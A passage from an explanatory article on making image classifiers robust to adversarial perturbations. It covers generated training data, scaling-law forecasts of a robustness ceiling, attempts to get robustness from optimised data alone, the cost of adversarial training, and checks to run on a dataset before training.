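Gowal and colleagues explain this with idealised conditions. A network with unlimited capacity needs accurate labels, few adversarial images among those generated, and some chance of generating every realistic image. A smaller network has no capacity to spare for unrealistic images, so it also needs the generated images to be distributed like real ones. In practice, generated images help even when their labels are quite inaccurate. When the labelling network was only 74.47% accurate, the final network still reached 58.15% robust accuracy, compared with 60.73% with good labels and about 54.4% with no generated images.

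A generator can only fill in plausible images between the ones it has seen, so it can't add facts about the world that its training data lack. This limit seems to matter on Tiny-ImageNet. Wang and colleagues raised robust accuracy there from 21.56% to 23.40% with a million images from a generator trained on Tiny-ImageNet alone. A generator trained on the much larger ImageNet raised it to 31.30%. The second generator in effect brought in outside data, so success on CIFAR-10 doesn't mean that every small dataset can be usefully expanded without such data.

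*Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) found that classifiers trained on images from a diffusion model were consistently more robust when they were also trained to match the model's internal representations. The images evidently don't contain everything useful that the diffusion model has learned.

### Is there a ceiling?

Bartoldson and colleagues tried to predict how far this approach can go. They adversarially trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on up to 100 million generated images of varying quality, and fitted formulas to the results. One of them is

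$$L=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+E$$

L is a test loss that combines clean and attacked images, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training images. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. B and E depend on the FID of the generated images, so lower image quality makes each extra image less useful and raises E.

The formulas were useful in the short run. According to them, Wang and colleagues' network was too large for its dataset. A network with less than a third as many parameters, trained on more images with the same amount of computing, scored about a point higher.

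The formulas predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, even with perfect generated images. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, compared with a little over 10²¹ for the record model. That is roughly 3,000 years of work for 25,000 of the graphics processors current in 2024. The forecast is fragile because it extrapolates across nine orders of magnitude from one family of networks and one dataset. Still, more data alone would close the gap only if robust accuracy grew far faster than the formulas predict.

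Bartoldson and colleagues then looked at the 2,629 test images on which AutoAttack had fooled their best model. Three members of the team and GPT-4 tried to classify the attacked versions. The people averaged about 64% correct, much worse than on the originals. Some attacked images no longer showed a recognizable object, and others clearly showed an object of the wrong class. The team judged 727 of the attacked images invalid, meaning that the original label no longer fitted.

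If people classified all the other attacked images correctly, their accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling. The match may be partly luck, because there were only three participants and the extrapolation was long. The attack was also designed to fool the network, so the result doesn't measure how well people resist attacks aimed at them. But the study shows that 100% is the wrong target at 8/255, because a budget of that size sometimes lets the attacker change what the picture shows. Attacks made during adversarial training can also produce invalid images, which adds to the label noise described earlier.

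Invalid images don't explain why networks score lower than people. Removing them raises the network's score to 79.49% and the estimate for people to 96.46%, which leaves the gap at about 17 points.

### Can data do it without adversarial training?

Every model in the table above used adversarial training. Carmon and colleagues also gave the same 550,000 images to a network with standard training. It reached 96.4% clean accuracy but 0% robust accuracy at 8/255, so more ordinary data by itself gave no protection at that perturbation size.

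A specially designed dataset might do better. Tsilivis, Su and Kempe (2022) tried to build one in *Can we achieve robustness from data alone?* Adversarial training looks for the parameters that do best under attack, whereas they looked for the training images that do. The obstacle is that, to find out how changing one training pixel affects the final network, one would normally have to retrain it. They avoided this by using kernel regression, which predicts the label of a new image x directly from the training images X and their labels Y:

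$$\hat f(x)=K(x,X)^{\top}K(X,X)^{-1}\,Y$$

K measures how similar two images are. They chose a version of K, the neural tangent kernel, that describes how an extremely wide neural network behaves after training. Because the prediction is an explicit formula, they could calculate how each training pixel affects it. Their algorithm repeats four steps:

1. Take a fresh batch of real images.
2. Attack them with PGD, using the current training set to make the predictions.
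3. Measure the loss on the attacked images.
4. Adjust the pixels and labels of the training set to lower that loss.

The optimised images look much like the originals. Tsilivis and colleagues then used standard training to fit ordinary networks to 40,000 of these CIFAR-10 images, and tested the networks against adversarial perturbations of up to 8/255.

| Network | Clean accuracy | PGD | AutoAttack |
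|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 72.10% | 67.03% | 0.00% |
| AlexNet | 68.87% | 49.06% | 0.89% |
| VGG11 | 74.88% | 53.18% | 0.27% |
| ResNet20 | 81.53% | 0.20% | 0.00% |

Under PGD, the small network looks more than twice as robust as an adversarially trained copy, which scores 31.49%. Under AutoAttack, the small network has no robustness, while the adversarially trained copy still scores 26.18%. PGD failed because the optimised data had made the networks overconfident, so their gradients almost vanished around correctly classified images. Other researchers had seen this effect in defences that altered the model, but here the training data alone produced it.

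The robustified dataset of Ilyas and colleagues fails in the same way at this budget. The small network's accuracy falls from 52.91% under PGD to 0.00% under AutoAttack. Tsilivis and colleagues take this to refute the claim that standard training on suitable data can be a defence. Their conclusion is right for 8/255 but too strong for smaller budgets, where Li and colleagues found that some robustness survives AutoAttack.

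Such a dataset may still exist, even though two methods have failed to produce one. The kernels used to optimise the images imitate quite simple networks, and the images gave ResNet20 almost no protection even against PGD, so they may not have suited modern designs. So far, all the large gains from data have come from using more of it in adversarial training.

### What the repair costs

Attacking each batch in ten steps makes a training step take about nine times as much computation as usual. The record CIFAR-10 model, which only sorts tiny pictures into ten classes, needed a few per cent of the computation that went into Llama 7B, a language model trained on a trillion tokens.

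Robust models also remain less accurate on clean images, though extra data have narrowed the gap. A standard 28-10 network classifies about 96% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly. Wang and colleagues' adversarially trained version got 84.55% without generated images and 92.44% with 20 million of them, so the gap shrank from about 11 points to under 4. Results are worse on harder datasets. On CIFAR-100, Bunzel finds that the ten most robust models average 74.87% clean accuracy, 21 points below the best standard model, and the leader on RobustBench has a robust accuracy of only 42.67%. On full-size ImageNet, at 4/255, Gowal and colleagues gained less than a point from generated images.

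In theory, more data may not always reduce the loss of clean accuracy that comes with adversarial training. Chen, Min and colleagues (2020) prove in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* that in Gaussian and Bernoulli models, enlarging the training set can widen the difference in clean error between adversarially trained and standard classifiers before narrowing it. *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020) describes cases in which more data make the robust model itself less accurate on clean inputs. The CIFAR-10 results show no sign of this so far.

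The protection also covers only the kind of change that the developer trained for. Wang and colleagues trained separate networks for the L-infinity and L2 budgets, so their 70.69% and 84.86% belong to different models, and neither figure measures how a network would handle the other attack or a change of background. More images from the same source repeat its shortcuts. If every truck in the training set has a handwritten 1 above it, as in Shah and colleagues' experiment, a good image generator trained on that set will draw the digit too.

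### What to check in a dataset before training

A developer can test whether a dataset is too small for robustness by repeating Schmidt and colleagues' experiment on a modest scale. The developer adversarially trains a small network on a quarter of the data, then half, then all of it, with the classes in equal proportion each time. If robust accuracy on held-out images is still climbing after clean accuracy has levelled off, more images should help, and they probably don't need labels. A large gap between robust accuracy on the training images and on held-out images also suggests that more images would help.

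Plotting the distribution of the input values is also easy. If nearly all of them lie close to two extremes, as in scanned text, a thresholding layer may greatly reduce the amount of training data needed. The evidence comes from MNIST. The method failed on CIFAR-10, which shows that the benefit does not extend to ordinary photographs.

Gowal and colleagues devised a way to check generated images without training a robust model. They took 10,000 images from each generator and found each one's nearest neighbour among the training images, the test images and the other generated images, using the internal features of a standard network to measure distance. Ideally, each group would supply a third of the neighbours. If most are training images, the generator adds little new. If most are other generated images, its output is either unrealistic or repetitive.

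| Generator | Neighbours that are also generated | FID | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bell curve for each class | 99.65% | 117.62 | 55.37% |
| VDVAE | 75.89% | 26.44 | 55.51% |
| BigGAN | 70.22% | 13.78 | 55.99% |
| StyleGAN2 | 44.65% | 2.57 | 58.17% |
| Diffusion model | 41.54% | 3.15 | 60.73% |

The neighbour check ranks all five generators in the same order as robust accuracy, while FID reverses the top two. Five generators on one dataset are not much evidence, but the check takes little compute. A developer should run it on a separate held-out set and keep the test images for the final evaluation.

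Experiments also support some checks for the faults covered earlier. A developer can count the examples in each class, look for wrong labels among the training images that a robust network misclassifies, and, for text, rank words by how strongly they predict each label, as Wallace and colleagues did. Estimates of intrinsic dimension are still too inconsistent to be a useful check.
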